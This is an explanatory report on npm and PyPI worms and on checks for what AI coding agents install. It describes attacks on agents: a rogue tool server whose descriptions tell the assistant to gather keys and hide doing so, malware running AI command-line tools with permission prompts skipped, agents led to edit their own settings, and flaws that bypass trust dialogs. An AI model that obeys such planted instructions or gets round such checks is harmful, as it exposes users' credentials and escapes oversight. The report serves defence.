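# Checking files and updates before an AI agent installs them: scanning, provenance, sandboxing and their limits against worms

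## What AI agents install, and how a worm spreads through it

An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools, such as a shell, a file editor or a package manager. Its host is the program and the machine that run it and carry out its tool calls. When a person asks a coding agent for a feature, for example, the agent edits files, runs commands and installs whatever outside software the job needs, often without anyone reading that software first.

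Most of what AI agents install comes as packages. A package is a named, versioned bundle of code, and a package manager downloads it from a registry, the service that stores and distributes such bundles. JavaScript programmers mostly use npm, which is both a package manager and a registry and is owned by GitHub. Python programmers use the PyPI registry. Agents also install skills and tool servers, which are made for them. A skill is a folder of written instructions, with optional scripts, that an agent loads to gain an ability. Registries such as ClawHub distribute skills much as npm distributes code. A tool server is a program that offers tools to an agent, usually over a standard called the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Configuration files also matter because they set what an agent may do and can specify a command for the host to run.

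Anyone who can publish through these channels can publish something malicious. The part of a malicious file that does the harm is called its payload. A worm is malicious software or text that copies and spreads itself without its author's help. Several worms have spread through npm since September 2025.

### One request, from name to first use

Suppose a user tells a coding agent to "add a date library".

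The agent first needs a package name. It may recall one from training, or it may search and read registry pages, project descriptions and forum answers. These search results are the first text from strangers to reach the model, and whoever wrote them may have an interest in which package the agent picks.

The agent passes the name to the package manager, which looks up the available versions in the registry and picks one that fits the request. The package manager repeats this for every package the date library depends on, and for whatever those depend on in turn. One short request can bring in dozens of packages that neither the user nor the agent has heard of. If the project has a lockfile, a record of the exact version and hash of every package it uses, the package manager can follow that record. (A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file, which changes if the file changes.) Without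 a lockfile, the package manager usually takes the newest version that fits, even one published an hour ago.

Then the package manager downloads each package as a compressed archive and unpacks it. An npm archive holds the code and a manifest, which can list scripts for the package manager to run. At this point the strangers' code is on the disk but has not run.

An install script is code in a package that the package manager runs during installation. Legitimate packages use install scripts for tasks such as building a component for the user's machine. The script runs with the rights of whoever started the installation. Microsoft points out in its analysis of a 2026 worm that a script set for the "preinstall" stage runs before the installation has finished, and so before the project's own tests or the usual security checks. The screen can show no sign that anything is wrong. When a worm hit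 the software company Trigger.dev in November 2025, the engineer's install command completed normally, and the company never worked out which package had carried the payload.

npm's version 12, which GitHub announced in June 2026, turns install scripts off unless the user approves them. GitHub explains the change by the attackers' need for speed: an install script spares them the wait until somebody uses the package. But that later moment still comes. When the program loads the date library, the library's code runs with the program's rights, and with a coding agent this may be only minutes away, because the agent will probably run the tests to see whether its change works.

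The agent also takes in more text at this point. It reads the documentation to learn how to call the library, and it reads whatever the install script and the tests print to the terminal. Installing a skill and using it are almost the same step, since the agent uses a skill by reading it and doing what it describes.

### What changes when an agent does the installing

People never read most of what they installed either. Wiz's *Shai-Hulud 2.0 Aftermath* (2025), a security company's study of victims of the November worm, estimated that only 23 percent of infections happened on developers' machines. Most of the rest happened on automated build systems, which install packages on every run with nobody watching. Unattended installation was already normal before agents, which make it worse in more specific ways.

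The largest difference is that an agent may follow instructions in what it reads. *Securing the AI Agent* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how this works with tool servers, which advertise each tool with a name, a description in ordinary language and a list of inputs. The model treats the description as trusted context, so a malicious description can steer the model before it calls the tool. Yang and colleagues find no counterpart to this in older software. The same holds for instructions hidden in any document the agent has to process. Yang and colleagues add that an agent can end up acting beyond the authority of the person it works for.

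That authority is often considerable, because an agent in a developer's terminal typically runs under the developer's account. It can reach the developer's keys for code hosting, cloud services and package publishing, and so can any install script it triggers. Attackers have also used the agents themselves. In August 2025 they planted malware in Nx, a widely used build tool. Ruiz reports in *Shai-Hulud NPM supply chain attack* that the malware ran AI command-line tools it found on victims' machines, in modes that skip permission prompts, and used them to help search for files worth stealing.

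Agents probably also install dependencies more often than people do, because adding one takes them no effort. This is an inference from how agents work, and a count of installations could show it to be wrong.

### The worm's loop

A package worm spreads by using stolen credentials to publish infected releases. Somebody installs a poisoned release, and the payload runs either during installation or at first use. It searches the machine's files, environment variables and cloud services for credentials. These may include a publishing token, a stored string that lets a program publish releases in a maintainer's name. The payload uses that token to find the other packages the maintainer controls, add itself to them and publish the results as new releases. Other machines install those releases, and the process repeats with other people's credentials.

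GitHub's *Strengthening supply chain security* (2025) gives two reasons the loop is hard to contain. Packages depend on one another, so malware in one package reaches people who never chose that package. Attackers can also keep some of the stolen tokens and start a new campaign weeks or months after the first seems to be over.

The worm can spread from a machine only if its payload runs there and can reach a usable publishing credential. Two victims of the November 2025 wave show how much the spread depends on access to a credential.

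The worm reached Postman, which makes tools for software developers, through packages from another project, AsyncAPI. According to Chehab's *Root Cause Analysis*, the worm infected those packages shortly after 4 p.m. Pacific time on November 23. Five hours later, an automated build started at Postman for a repository that lacked a proper lockfile, so the build installed the infected versions. The secrets available to the build included a token that could publish Postman's packages. Seventeen of those packages still accepted a token without a second login step, and within fifteen minutes the worm had published three infected versions of each. Staff noticed the odd releases about three hours after the build began and revoked the tokens 27 minutes later. Chehab puts the exposure at about six hours, but his timeline runs nearly eleven hours from the start of the build to the removal of the last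 infected version.

At Trigger.dev the payload ran on an engineer's laptop and found no publishing token. The company also required a second login step for publishing. None of its packages became infected, so the worm's loop ended there. The theft did not: somebody used the engineer's stolen GitHub access for 17 hours, copied repositories 669 times and then overwrote 199 branches of code in about ten minutes. (Trigger.dev suspects that a person did the vandalism by hand, since no other victim reported anything like it.)

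### September 2025

The first wave was named Shai-Hulud after the sandworms in the *Dune* novels. GitHub's *Our plan for a more secure npm supply chain* reports that the company learned of the worm on September 14, and that it entered through maintainers' accounts and put malicious post-install scripts into popular packages. Wiz's *Shai-Hulud* (2025) called it the first successful self-propagating attack on npm.

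Accounts of how the worm began differ. Wiz traces it to GitHub tokens that the Nx malware stole in August, because several known Nx victims owned packages in the first infected batch. Ruiz adds that the first 49 packages carried traces of a Linux version favoured by security testers and attackers, which suggests that the attackers seeded them by hand. Trend Micro, another security company, says the worm started with a phishing email that posed as an npm security alert. GitHub's wording is consistent with both accounts. The Nx link is better supported, since Wiz and Ruiz cite overlapping victims and traces left in the packages. If it is correct, the attackers launched the worm with tokens that had been stolen earlier and kept for later use.

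Counts of the compromised packages also differ. On September 23, CISA's *Widespread Supply Chain Compromise Impacting npm Ecosystem* (2025), an alert from the US government's cybersecurity agency, reported over 500, while Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Ongoing Supply Chain Attack Involving npm Packages* (2025) reported over 180. GitHub, which owns the registry and was best placed to know, removed more than 500. Wiz's early count found that the worm had published the secrets of 36 users and copies of private repositories belonging to 8. Ruiz reports that a later search for those copied repositories returned close to 700.

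GitHub stopped the wave by taking down the infected packages and making npm refuse any upload that contained known traces of the malware. The upload block directly stopped the worm from spreading, because it could no longer use stolen tokens to publish copies that contained those traces. The block works only as long as new copies still contain known traces.

### November 2025

GitHub describes the next worm's payload as multi-stage and harder to detect, and takes the short gap between the waves as a sign that the attackers were studying the defences. The worm's install script now ran before installation instead of after it. Ruiz reports that the September worm fetched up to 20 of a maintainer's packages at a time; Datadog's *The Shai-Hulud 2.0 npm worm* (2025) found that the new one targeted up to 100.

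Makari, in *Shai Hulud Attacks Persist Through GitHub Actions Vulnerabilities*, traced the attack to flawed GitHub workflows at AsyncAPI and at PostHog, an analytics company. Workflows are scripts that test, build or publish code when something happens in a repository. PostHog's workflow let code in an outsider's proposed change run during the project's automated checks, before anyone had accepted the change. The flaw had been there for 74 days, and PostHog had not addressed GitHub's warning about it.

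On November 25, *New wave of widespread supply chain compromise impacting npm ecosystem* (2025), from New Zealand's NCSC, counted almost 500 affected packages. Datadog merged the lists of seven security companies and counted 796 packages, with 1,092 infected versions and over 20 million weekly downloads combined. The worm published what it stole in new public GitHub repositories, so outsiders could count those too. Wiz's *Snipping the Long Tail of Shai-Hulud 2.0* counted more than 29,000 repositories from more than 12,000 machines.

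In Wiz's study of the victims, two packages accounted for over 60 percent of infections, and the leading one belonged to Postman. That single token in Postman's build system therefore led to more infections than hundreds of other infected packages. Wiz also found that 99 percent of infections came from the preinstall script, so switching off install scripts would have prevented nearly all of them.

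Datadog saw the last infected package appear at 6 p.m. UTC on November 24, the day the outbreak became public, and new infections dropped sharply once npm had removed the packages. But for a month the worm went on creating 100 to 200 repositories a day. Wiz traced over 90 percent of these late cases to an infected code editor extension, also from AsyncAPI. The extension registry had withdrawn the bad version and restored an older one, but editors replace an extension only when a higher version number appears, so the infected copies stayed installed. On December 24 AsyncAPI published a clean version with a higher number, and within five days the daily count of new repositories was down to a handful.

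Later worms have kept the loop and added new ways to spread. Akamai reports that attackers hijacked the release process of TanStack, a family of web libraries, in May 2026. Elastic's *Shai-Hulud strikes again* dates the next large wave to August 4, 2026, and Microsoft counted more than 400 packages in it. That worm also used stolen GitHub access to plant configuration files for Claude and the Visual Studio Code editor in victims' repositories. A developer could then start the payload again just by working in one of those repositories with either tool. By October, Trent (2026) had described an infected release of Tensorlake, a package for building sandboxes for AI agents, in *Self-Propagating Supply-Chain Worms Are Now Routine*.

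### Code that runs, and text that an agent obeys

All of these worms are code that a computer executes, and they behave the same way whenever the conditions are the same. Even the planted Claude configuration worked by causing a program to run, and did not depend on persuading a model.

A worm made of text would spread differently. An agent would read a passage in a skill, a document or a message, treat it as an instruction, and write it somewhere that another agent will read it. The model's compliance replaces the install script. Such a worm may fail with one model and succeed with the next, and an agent could reword it as it passes it on, leaving a registry no fixed pattern to block. Researchers have built worms of this kind in experiments. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) warns against conflating them with package malware. It treats the November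 worm as strong evidence that package malware can spread fast and carry a destructive payload, but as no evidence of an epidemic that passes from model to model. That worm tried to erase the user's files when it could neither spread nor send out what it had stolen.

The distinction matters for defence because some checks see only code. In the order in which an agent or its host can apply them, the checks and their questions are these:

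1. Fix the version: exactly which files will arrive, and have they been public long enough for others to find a fault? A waiting period is a minimum age that a release must reach before anyone may install it.
2. Verify the origin: who or what made these files? A provenance attestation is a signed statement of which build system made a file, and from which source. Trusted publishing replaces the stored publishing token with a short-lived identity for one build job.
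3. Scan: does anything in the code or the instructions look harmful? A static scan examines files without running them, by fixed rules, program analysis or a language model. Its detection rate is the share of malicious items that it flags, and its false-positive rate the share of harmless ones.
4. Run it in a test sandbox, an isolated machine: what does the change actually do?
5. Decide: do the findings justify installing the change, holding it for a person or rejecting it?
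6. Install with limited permissions: if the change is harmful after all, what can it reach? A containment sandbox limits files, network and credentials while the change is installed and in use.
7. Check again: has the installed item changed since, or has somebody learned something new about it?

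## Deciding which changes to check, and where to place the check

A host can apply these checks only to changes it detects, so its owner first needs an inventory of everything that can alter what the agent does or what the machine runs. Most software teams already have part of this inventory in a lockfile, which lists their packages. An ordinary package scanner examines the packages named in that file or in the project's manifest. On a machine with a coding agent, this leaves out much of the inventory, and a worm exploited several of the gaps in February 2026.

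### SANDWORM_MODE

Socket, a company that monitors package registries, found the worm and named it SANDWORM_MODE after switches in its code. According to Help Net Security's *Self-spreading npm malware targets developers in new supply chain attack*, two accounts published it in 19 npm packages whose names resembled those of popular tools such as Claude Code, OpenClaw and supports-color. The packages still did what the originals did.

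The payload started when a program loaded the package, according to CrowdStrike's *Denying the Worm* (2026), so turning off install scripts would not have stopped it. Its first stage took cryptocurrency keys within seconds, along with access tokens and other secrets. The second stage waited 48 to 96 hours on developers' machines but ran at once on build servers, which may exist for only a few minutes. Socket, quoted in SecurityWeek, says the attackers delayed the more noticeable activity so that a short sandbox run would miss it. CrowdStrike adds that the delay can be long enough for a company to have deleted its log of the installation before the harm happens.

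The second stage spread the worm through stolen npm and GitHub access. It also wrote a rogue tool server to the disk and registered it in the settings of Claude Code, Claude Desktop, Cursor, Continue and Windsurf. In *SANDWORM_MODE*, Raj (2026) found that every tool description on that server hid the same instruction, which told the assistant to read private keys and cloud credentials, pass them to the tool and not mention it. CrowdStrike describes this as theft, but Raj found that the server saved the credentials in a local folder, and he found no code that sent them anywhere. His account is more specific, and it suggests that the attackers had not finished this part.

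The worm also changed the template that Git, the version control program, uses to set up new repositories. Every repository the developer later created or cloned would then contain the worm's hooks, which are commands that Git runs at set moments, such as a commit.

Deleting the bad package does not undo any of this. A package scan of the cleaned project would find nothing wrong, and the next session with the assistant would start the rogue server again.

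### What belongs on the inventory

**Packages** take effect during installation or at first use. A package scanner that reads the lockfile covers both the direct packages, which the project's manifest names, and the indirect packages they depend on.

**Skills.** A skill takes effect when the agent reads it. A package scanner may recognise the scripts in a skill's folder as code, but it has no rules for judging the written instructions. Yang and colleagues audit skills separately, checking for embedded instructions and for permissions beyond what the skill needs.

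A tool-server entry is a few lines in a settings file that name a command, which the host runs when a session starts. In *TrustFall*, a study by the security company Adversa AI, Utevsky notes that the entry can hold an entire program, which leaves no separate file for a scanner to open. Other entries make the host fetch an npm package that does not appear in the project's lockfile. A later change to an approved entry needs its own check.

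Many coding agents read a project instruction file, such as `AGENTS.md`, when they start work in a folder. The file contains only text, and package scanners ignore it. The Hacker News (2026) describes a Cursor flaw in which such a file directed the agent to a second repository hidden inside the project's own. When the agent carried out a routine Git operation there, a hook ran the attacker's code. Cursor fixed the flaw in version 2.5.

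**Hooks and editor tasks** run a command when a certain event occurs, such as the agent editing a file, a developer committing, or somebody opening a folder. Oasis Security's *Open Repo, Get Pwned (Cursor RCE)* (2025) showed that Cursor shipped with its Workspace Trust feature off, so a task in a stranger's project could run as soon as a developer opened the folder. Build workflows belong in the same group, and SANDWORM_MODE added one to its victims' repositories. Package scanners generally don't examine hooks, editor tasks or build workflows.

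Claude Code updates itself by default, and a new version takes effect the next time it starts. This delivers security fixes quickly, but an update can also remove a protection. Utevsky reports that older versions of Claude Code warned about a project's tool servers and offered to leave them off, and that version 2.1 replaced the warning with a general question about trusting the folder. Scanners also have trouble with AI software. Yang and colleagues found that many projects use build numbers or a moving "latest" label instead of the ordinary version numbers scanners are designed to read, so scanners miss some problems and raise false alarms.

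Some model file formats can run code when loaded. Pickle, Python's built-in format for saving objects and long the usual one for PyTorch models, stores instructions for rebuilding an object. These instructions can import and call functions, including ones that run shell commands. They run when the file is loaded, so the harm can happen before anyone uses the model. Since version 2.6, PyTorch has by default limited what a pickle file may call. A safetensors file holds a header, which gives each array's name, number type, shape and position, followed by the raw numbers. The format has no way to call a function, so loading such a file should not run code from it. However, a bug in the loading program could still make it unsafe, and some model repositories supply Python scripts alongside the numbers. Package scanners usually open neither pickle nor safetensors files.

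### Configuration that took effect before the user agreed

Donenfeld and Vanunu (2026) explain in *Caught in the Hook* that agent settings are stored in a project's repository so that developers who clone it get the same setup as their teammates. Cloning a stranger's project also brings in the stranger's settings, so coding agents usually ask whether the user trusts a folder when they first open it. In 2025 and 2026, researchers repeatedly found agents that acted on a project's settings before the user had answered.

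Anthropic disclosed several such flaws in Claude Code. Its October 2025 advisory, reproduced in GitLab's *CVE-2025-59536* (2025), covered a flaw that let a project's code run before the user accepted the trust dialog. Donenfeld and Vanunu had found that this happened because a project's settings could approve the project's own tool servers. They then found that a project could redirect Claude Code's traffic to another server, and that Claude Code sent its first requests, which contained the user's access key, before the user had answered the dialog. Anthropic fixed the redirection flaw in December.

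Before version 2.1.53, the next flaw let a project's settings file select a permissive mode that made Claude Code skip the trust dialog, according to Anthropic's text in OSV's *GHSA-mmgp-wc2j-qcv7* (2026). The next advisory, which GitLab also carries, described a repository that could pass itself off as a folder the user had already trusted. Crosley (2026), in *The Repo Shouldn't Get to Vote on Its Own Trust*, counts 37 days between the two advisories and finds the same mistake in both, which was letting files from the repository influence the decision to trust it.

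Other vendors made similar errors. Mill and Vanunu's *CVE-2025-61260* (2025) reports that OpenAI's Codex CLI ran a project's tool servers without asking the user. Their tests found the flaw gone in version 0.23.0, but GitLab's *CVE-2025-61260* (2026) lists that version as still vulnerable, so a later version is the safer choice. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-64109* (2025) records that Cursor's command-line agent also started a project's tool server without warning. Cursor fixed this in September 2025.

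Five months after that fix, Cursor released a feature with the same weakness. Infosecurity Magazine's *Cursor Security Bug Allowed Repositories to Execute Commands Before Trust Verification* reports that the security company Manifold told Cursor about it in July 2026. Within three days, Cursor made the command wait until after the trust question, but it published no advisory, so a team that relied on advisories would not have heard of the weakness. Manifold says the command still runs outside the sandbox.

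A build server has no user to ask whether a folder should be trusted, so Google's Gemini CLI trusted every folder automatically, even when it was reviewing a stranger's proposed change. The Hacker News reports that the resulting flaw received a severity score of 10 out of 10. Google's fix requires explicit trust, and GitLab's *GHSA-wpqr-6v78-jr5g* (2026) includes Google's warning that existing build workflows may break.

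Researchers found all of these flaws, but attackers know about this method too. The worm of August 2026 planted configuration files for Claude in its victims' repositories.

Even an agent that waits for an answer may tell the user too little. Utevsky tested Claude Code, Gemini CLI, Cursor CLI and Copilot CLI, and each started the project's tool servers as soon as the user agreed to trust the folder. Only Gemini CLI listed the servers by name. Anthropic rejected the report because, in its view, a user who trusts a folder has consented to all of its configuration. Utevsky accepts that Anthropic may draw the line there, but argues that people cannot consent to something the dialog never mentions. Anthropic's rule suits a user who has read the settings, but someone who has just cloned a project to look around has not. For that person, a "yes" amounts to installing software, so the check should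 come before the user agrees.

### Four places for the check

A check at the registry can protect every user at once. It can compare a release with the previous version, with the package whose name it resembles and with everything else from the same account. Raj's employer, Endor Labs, says that its scanner flagged the SANDWORM_MODE packages two to five minutes after publication. The signs included a large scrambled payload and a series of lookalike names from one author. This is a vendor's figure for its own product, and a flag helps only the people who receive it. npm deleted the packages after Socket warned about them. A registry check cannot cover a project that the agent clones from GitHub, or a settings file inside it.

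A company mirror is an internal server that fetches packages from public registries for an organisation's machines and keeps copies. If the network blocks every other route, all package downloads pass through the mirror, whether a person, an agent or a build job starts them. The mirror can refuse releases that are very new or that a scanner has flagged. Its logs also record which machines fetched a bad release, which helps when nobody can tell which package carried the payload, as happened at Trigger.dev. Files that arrive through Git, as editor extensions or in a skill folder bypass the mirror unless the company extends it to cover them. Somebody also has to run the mirror and deal with developers whose downloads it refuses.

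The host receives each tool call before it takes effect and also has the user's request, so it can stop a command that adds an unrequested package, or an edit to a settings file. Codex can send approval requests to a second agent, which looks for data theft, credential probing and destructive actions. If that agent does not respond in time, Codex denies the request (Vaughan, 2026, *Codex CLI Permission Profiles*).

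The host checks only what the agent does through its tools. It can approve an install command without checking what the package's code will do afterwards. SANDWORM_MODE edited the assistants' settings through an ordinary process writing to an ordinary file, so there was no tool call to inspect. Tool servers that start with the session also run before there is any tool call to check. Utevsky adds that filters on the text of commands have failed in open-source coding agents, because the shell may run something different from the text the filter examined. A setting can also switch the check off. Until version 0.39.1, Gemini CLI ignored its list of permitted tools in automatic approval mode.

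Security software that monitors running processes catches a little of what the host misses. CrowdStrike, which sells such software, studied 14 of SANDWORM_MODE's behaviours. Nine produced a signal, and only two were distinctive enough to show to customers as alerts. The others looked like normal work, since release automation also publishes packages and coding assistants also write settings files. The result is easier to believe because CrowdStrike had good reason to report a better one.

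A build server starts from a clean copy of the project, so a check there can examine exactly what the developers have committed, including settings, instruction files and workflows, and can block the change. The check comes too late for a developer whose agent has already run the change, and it can't read the settings in that developer's home folder, where SANDWORM_MODE put its entries. Attackers can also target the check itself. Utevsky showed that Anthropic's official GitHub action for Claude Code would start a tool server from a proposed change without showing a dialog, and the server sent the job's secrets to an outside address. The checking job should therefore read the files without running an agent or any of the project's code, and it should hold no credentials.

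An organisation with time to set up checks in only two of the four places should probably check packages at the mirror and configuration at the host, because both checks can run before a change takes effect on a developer's machine.

### Keeping the check out of the agent's reach

An agent running under the developer's account can usually change any file that the developer can. If the list of approved tool servers is one of those files, a malicious message can lead the agent to add a server to it. Tenable describes a Cursor flaw in which a crafted Slack message could make the agent edit its own tool-server settings, and Cursor ran the new command before the user could reject the edit. Vulners' *CVE-2026-48124 Cursor Desktop sandbox escape via Claude hook configuration* records another, in which Cursor versions before 3.0.0 ran hooks from a settings file that the agent itself could create.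 Malware running under the same account can make such edits without a model's help.

The rules therefore need to be stored where the developer's account cannot write. Claude Code has managed settings for this purpose, which override the command line and every project file, according to Anthropic's *Settings files and precedence*. PromptArmor's *Claude managed-settings.json · Codex requirements.toml* describes how an organisation can use them to block all hooks, permission rules and tool servers except its own. Utevsky recommends them to individual developers too, and says that they stop the whole *TrustFall* attack on a machine where they are set.

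The file must belong to the machine's administrator. kevindebenedetti points out in *Claude Code* that if the file were a link to a copy in the developer's own folder, Claude Code could rewrite the policy that governs it. The protection also fails if the agent has administrator rights. A file on the laptop does not apply to sessions on Anthropic's servers, for which Anthropic offers separate managed settings.

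Vaughan reports that Codex also keeps a project's `.git`, `.agents` and `.codex` folders read-only, even when the agent may write to the rest of the project folder. This stops the agent from planting a Git hook in `.git` or changing its own project settings.

Other files must stay writable, such as the lockfile, which an agent has to update when it adds a package. A check can use the lockfile to identify what has changed, but its rules should come from the mirror, the managed settings or a build workflow that the agent's account cannot edit.

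### An inventory for one small project

Suppose two developers use the coding agent Claude Code to maintain a clinic's JavaScript booking website. A package scanner would fully cover only the first two rows of their inventory.

| Item | When it takes effect | Does a package scanner cover it? | Check, and where |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 direct packages | During installation or at first use | Yes | Mirror refuses flagged or very new releases |
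| 140 indirect packages | During installation or at first use | Yes, from the lockfile | Mirror, as above; build server installs only what the lockfile lists |
| Skill for writing release notes, with one script | When the agent loads it | Perhaps the script, not the instructions | A developer reads both before adding the folder |
| Tool-server entry for the test database | At the start of a session in a trusted folder | No | Managed settings allow this server and no other |
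| `AGENTS.md` | When the agent starts work in the folder | No | Build server blocks changes until the second developer approves |
| Agent hook that tidies edited files | After each edit | No | Managed settings define it and block project hooks |
| Git hooks and the Git template | At a commit, push or checkout | No | A daily job under another account compares them with a saved copy |
| Editor task that starts a test site | When somebody opens the folder, if the editor allows it | No | Workspace Trust stays on; second developer approves changes |
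| Build workflow | At the next push or proposed change | No | The agent's GitHub access excludes workflow files |
| Agent settings in each home folder | At the next session | No | The daily job compares these too |
| Claude Code itself | At the next start after an update | Usually not | Updates stay automatic; a developer tries the trust dialog on a harmless project after each major one |
| Model that detects a message's language, in safetensors format | When the website loads it | No | Build server rejects pickle files |

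## Fixing the exact version, and waiting before installing it

The clinic's booking website lists 8 packages in its manifest but installs 148. Before examining what any of them contains, a host can fix exactly which files will be installed and check how long they have been public. Both steps take little effort, and a program can apply them to an agent's installations without human review.

### From a name to one file

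A manifest usually specifies a range of versions. A version number such as 2.4.1 has three parts. By convention, a publisher raises the last part for a fix, the middle part for an addition that should break nothing, and the first part for a change that may break other people's code. In npm's notation, as Datadog Security Labs describes it, `^1.0.0` allows any compatible addition or fix, `~2.2.0` allows only fixes, and `3.2.2` allows only that version.

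A package manager usually installs the newest version that fits the range a project allows, so a poisoned release can enter projects whose owners have changed nothing. In October 2026 an attacker published version 5.8.3 of a component shared by the tools of SubQuery, which index blockchain data. Other SubQuery packages specified `~5.8.2` or `^5.8.2`, so they accepted the new version without a new release of their own. StepSecurity's *Top CI/CD Security Incidents* counts 19 packages with a possible path to it. Loose ranges are common. After attackers poisoned LiteLLM, a Python library for calling AI models, in March 2026, Willison (2026) reported a count of 2,337 packages that depended on it, 88 percent of which had version rules that would have let the bad releases in.

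A lockfile fixes a project to the package versions it has already chosen and records their hashes. On later installs, the package manager hashes each downloaded package and stops if the result differs from the recorded hash. Any package it installs is therefore identical to the one recorded earlier, even if someone has since tampered with the registry, the mirror or the connection.

Whether the lockfile fixes the exact versions depends on which command the agent runs. `npm install` may rewrite the lockfile when it no longer fits the manifest, while `npm ci` installs only what the lockfile lists and fails if the two disagree. Phoenix Security, a security company, recommends `npm ci`. An agent can use it except when asked to add or update a package. In that case, the changed lines of the lockfile show exactly what still needs checking.

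Fixing the version number does not fix the exact file on PyPI, because one release can hold several files for different systems. When attackers poisoned LiteLLM again in October 2026, all seven ready-built files of version 1.107.0 carried the payload, but StepSecurity found none in the source archive of the same version. For some years, an attacker with a stolen token could also add a new file to a version that people had trusted for months. Trent (2026) reports in *npm, PyPI, and Registry Changes You Should Actually Use in 2026* that since July 2026, PyPI has refused new files for any release more than 14 days old. This limit affects few honest publishers. PyPI found that only 56 of its top 15,000 packages had added a file for Python 3.14 more than 14 days after a release. The limit mainly helps projects that fix the version but not the hash. Trent also recommends pip's hash-checking mode,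 which rejects any file whose hash the project has not listed.

Neither a lockfile nor a hash shows whether the recorded file was safe. Suppose the clinic's agent adds a date library twenty minutes after an attacker poisons it. The lockfile now holds the poisoned file's hash, and every machine that follows the lockfile will install that file and reject any other. If the registry deletes the release, new downloads fail, but a company mirror may still hold a copy. The lockfile protects the project against later changes, so its value depends on what the registry offered when somebody last updated the lockfile.

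Build workflows often reuse steps from other repositories by naming a tag, a label such as `v2` that the repository's owner can move to different code. In June 2026, attackers rewrote the tags of a widely used release tool, codfish/semantic-release-action, according to *Dependency cooldowns* (Schneider, 2026). Workflows that named a tag could then get the new code under the old label. Naming the full hash of a commit (one saved state of a repository) prevents this, and also works for a skill that an agent copies from GitHub.

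### Names that look right and names that models invent

A lockfile doesn't help if the agent asked for the wrong package, because the wrong package also has a valid hash. The older form of this attack is typosquatting, registering a name very close to that of a popular package. SANDWORM_MODE used this method.

Language models are another source of wrong names because they sometimes recommend packages that do not exist. An attacker can register such a name and wait for a model to recommend it again. Seth Larson of the Python Software Foundation coined the term "slopsquatting" for this attack, according to *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code* (2026).

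In *We Have a Package for You!* (2025), Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues measured how often language models invent package names. They gave 16 models programming questions in Python and JavaScript, about half from Stack Overflow and half written by a language model, and collected 576,000 answers. They compared the package names in the answers with lists of the packages on PyPI and npm. On average, 5.2 percent of the names from commercial models were invented, compared with 21.7 percent from open models. The answers contained 205,474 different invented names, 81 percent of which came from only one model.

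Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, put the same questions to five models released between October 2025 and March 2026 by Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek. In the latest version, from November 2026, he checks package names against the live registries and counts one as missing only if two methods agree in two rounds at least 12 hours apart. He also corrects his earlier versions, which counted some correct code as invented because a Python package and its module can have different names. Between 3.6 and 5.0 percent of the package names in the answers were invented. The best commercial models of 2024 already did about as well, so the main change is that the one open model in the set, from DeepSeek, has caught up.

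All five models invented the same 104 package names. An attacker who registered one of these could reach users of four companies' models, although the registries' rules block some of the names. More than half of the 104 are one character away from the name of a real package, so a check for look-alike names would also catch many invented ones.

Attackers seem to have made little use of this opportunity so far. Of 2,282 invented names, 25 were registered within about six months. Churilov could confirm malware in only one of them, though he did not inspect the files of most of the others. He also found that the models still suggest at least 23 names under which the registries had already found and removed malware. The models answered from memory. An agent that searches the registry first may do better, but the study did not test this.

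Checking whether a package exists in the registry stops working as soon as somebody registers the name. *Names Can Hurt* (2026) tested small models that run on a user's own machine and found that half of the names the models invented already existed on PyPI, as low-quality squats or look-alikes. Churilov counts a name as invented only if no package had it when the model wrote it, so his percentages leave out such names and probably understate how often a model names the wrong package. A better check also covers the package's age, its number of users, and whether the project's own website gives that name. A small team can go further and let the agent add only packages from an approved list, with a person approving each new name.

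### Setting a waiting period

A package manager with a waiting period picks the newest release that is at least that old. The update bot Renovate had such a setting in 2019 because npm lets publishers withdraw a package within 72 hours, which could break projects that had just adopted it. In November 2025, the security engineer William Woodruff argued for waiting as a defence against attacks. JavaScript's package managers had already started to add the setting by then, and most others followed. Nesbitt (2026) keeps a survey of them in *Package Managers Need to Cool Down*.

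| Tool | Setting | Available since | Value for seven days |
|---|---|---|---|
| npm | `min-release-age` | 11.10.0, February 2026 | `7` |
| pnpm (JavaScript) | `minimumReleaseAge` | 10.16, September 2025 | `10080` |
| Yarn (JavaScript) | `npmMinimalAgeGate` | 4.10.0, September 2025 | `10080` |
| pip (Python) | `uploaded-prior-to` | 26.1 for relative ages | `P7D` |
| uv (Python) | `exclude-newer` | 0.9.17 for relative ages, December 2025 | `1 week` |
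| Bundler (Ruby) | `cooldown` | 4.0.13, June 2026 | `7` |
| Dependabot (update bot) | `default-days` | July 2025 | `7` |

The waiting period is set in days in npm but in minutes in pnpm and Yarn, so a `7` copied from npm's settings would give a wait of seven minutes.

Dependabot, GitHub's update bot, proposes new versions of a project's dependencies for developers to accept. Since July 14, 2026, it has waited three days by default before proposing an ordinary update. Snyk, a security company with a similar bot, waits 21 days and doesn't let users change this. These waits apply only to the bots' own proposals, so they don't affect an agent that runs `npm install` in a terminal. To delay those installations, the package manager or the mirror needs its own setting. Nesbitt found that the package managers for Go, PHP and Dart were still discussing a delay setting, and he found no discussion of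 one for Maven, Gradle or Swift's package manager. The code editor VS Code delays automatic extension updates by only two hours, and doesn't delay new installations or extensions from trusted publishers such as Microsoft and OpenAI.

Before the default changed, few projects waited. In *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects*, Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues (2026) studied the 1,462 active repositories with a working Dependabot configuration among the 10,000 most-starred on GitHub. By the end of April 2026, 135 had set a wait, and none had dropped it entirely. Almost two thirds of the general delays were seven days. This may be partly because zizmor, a tool that checks build workflows, warns by default about any Dependabot wait shorter than seven days. Warnings from such tools prompted 43 of the 75 adoptions that had security as their only stated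 reason.

A waiting period also depends on a reliable release date. npm and PyPI record when each release arrived, but for third-party workflow steps Dependabot uses the date of the commit behind the tag. Code committed 100 days ago and released yesterday therefore passes a seven-day wait.

Bundler does not apply its wait to versions already named in the lockfile. If one of the clinic's developers has no wait set and commits a lockfile containing an hour-old release, a colleague who does have one set may still install that release. The build server should therefore check the age of every version that a changed lockfile adds. StepSecurity sells such a check for npm packages. An agent may also be able to turn off the wait with a command-line option, such as Bundler's `--cooldown 0`. Setting the wait at the mirror prevents this if the agent cannot reach the public registry directly.

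### How long malicious releases stayed available

If the registry removes a malicious release before the waiting period ends, machines that wait will never install it. If the release stays available longer, they can still install it until it is removed.

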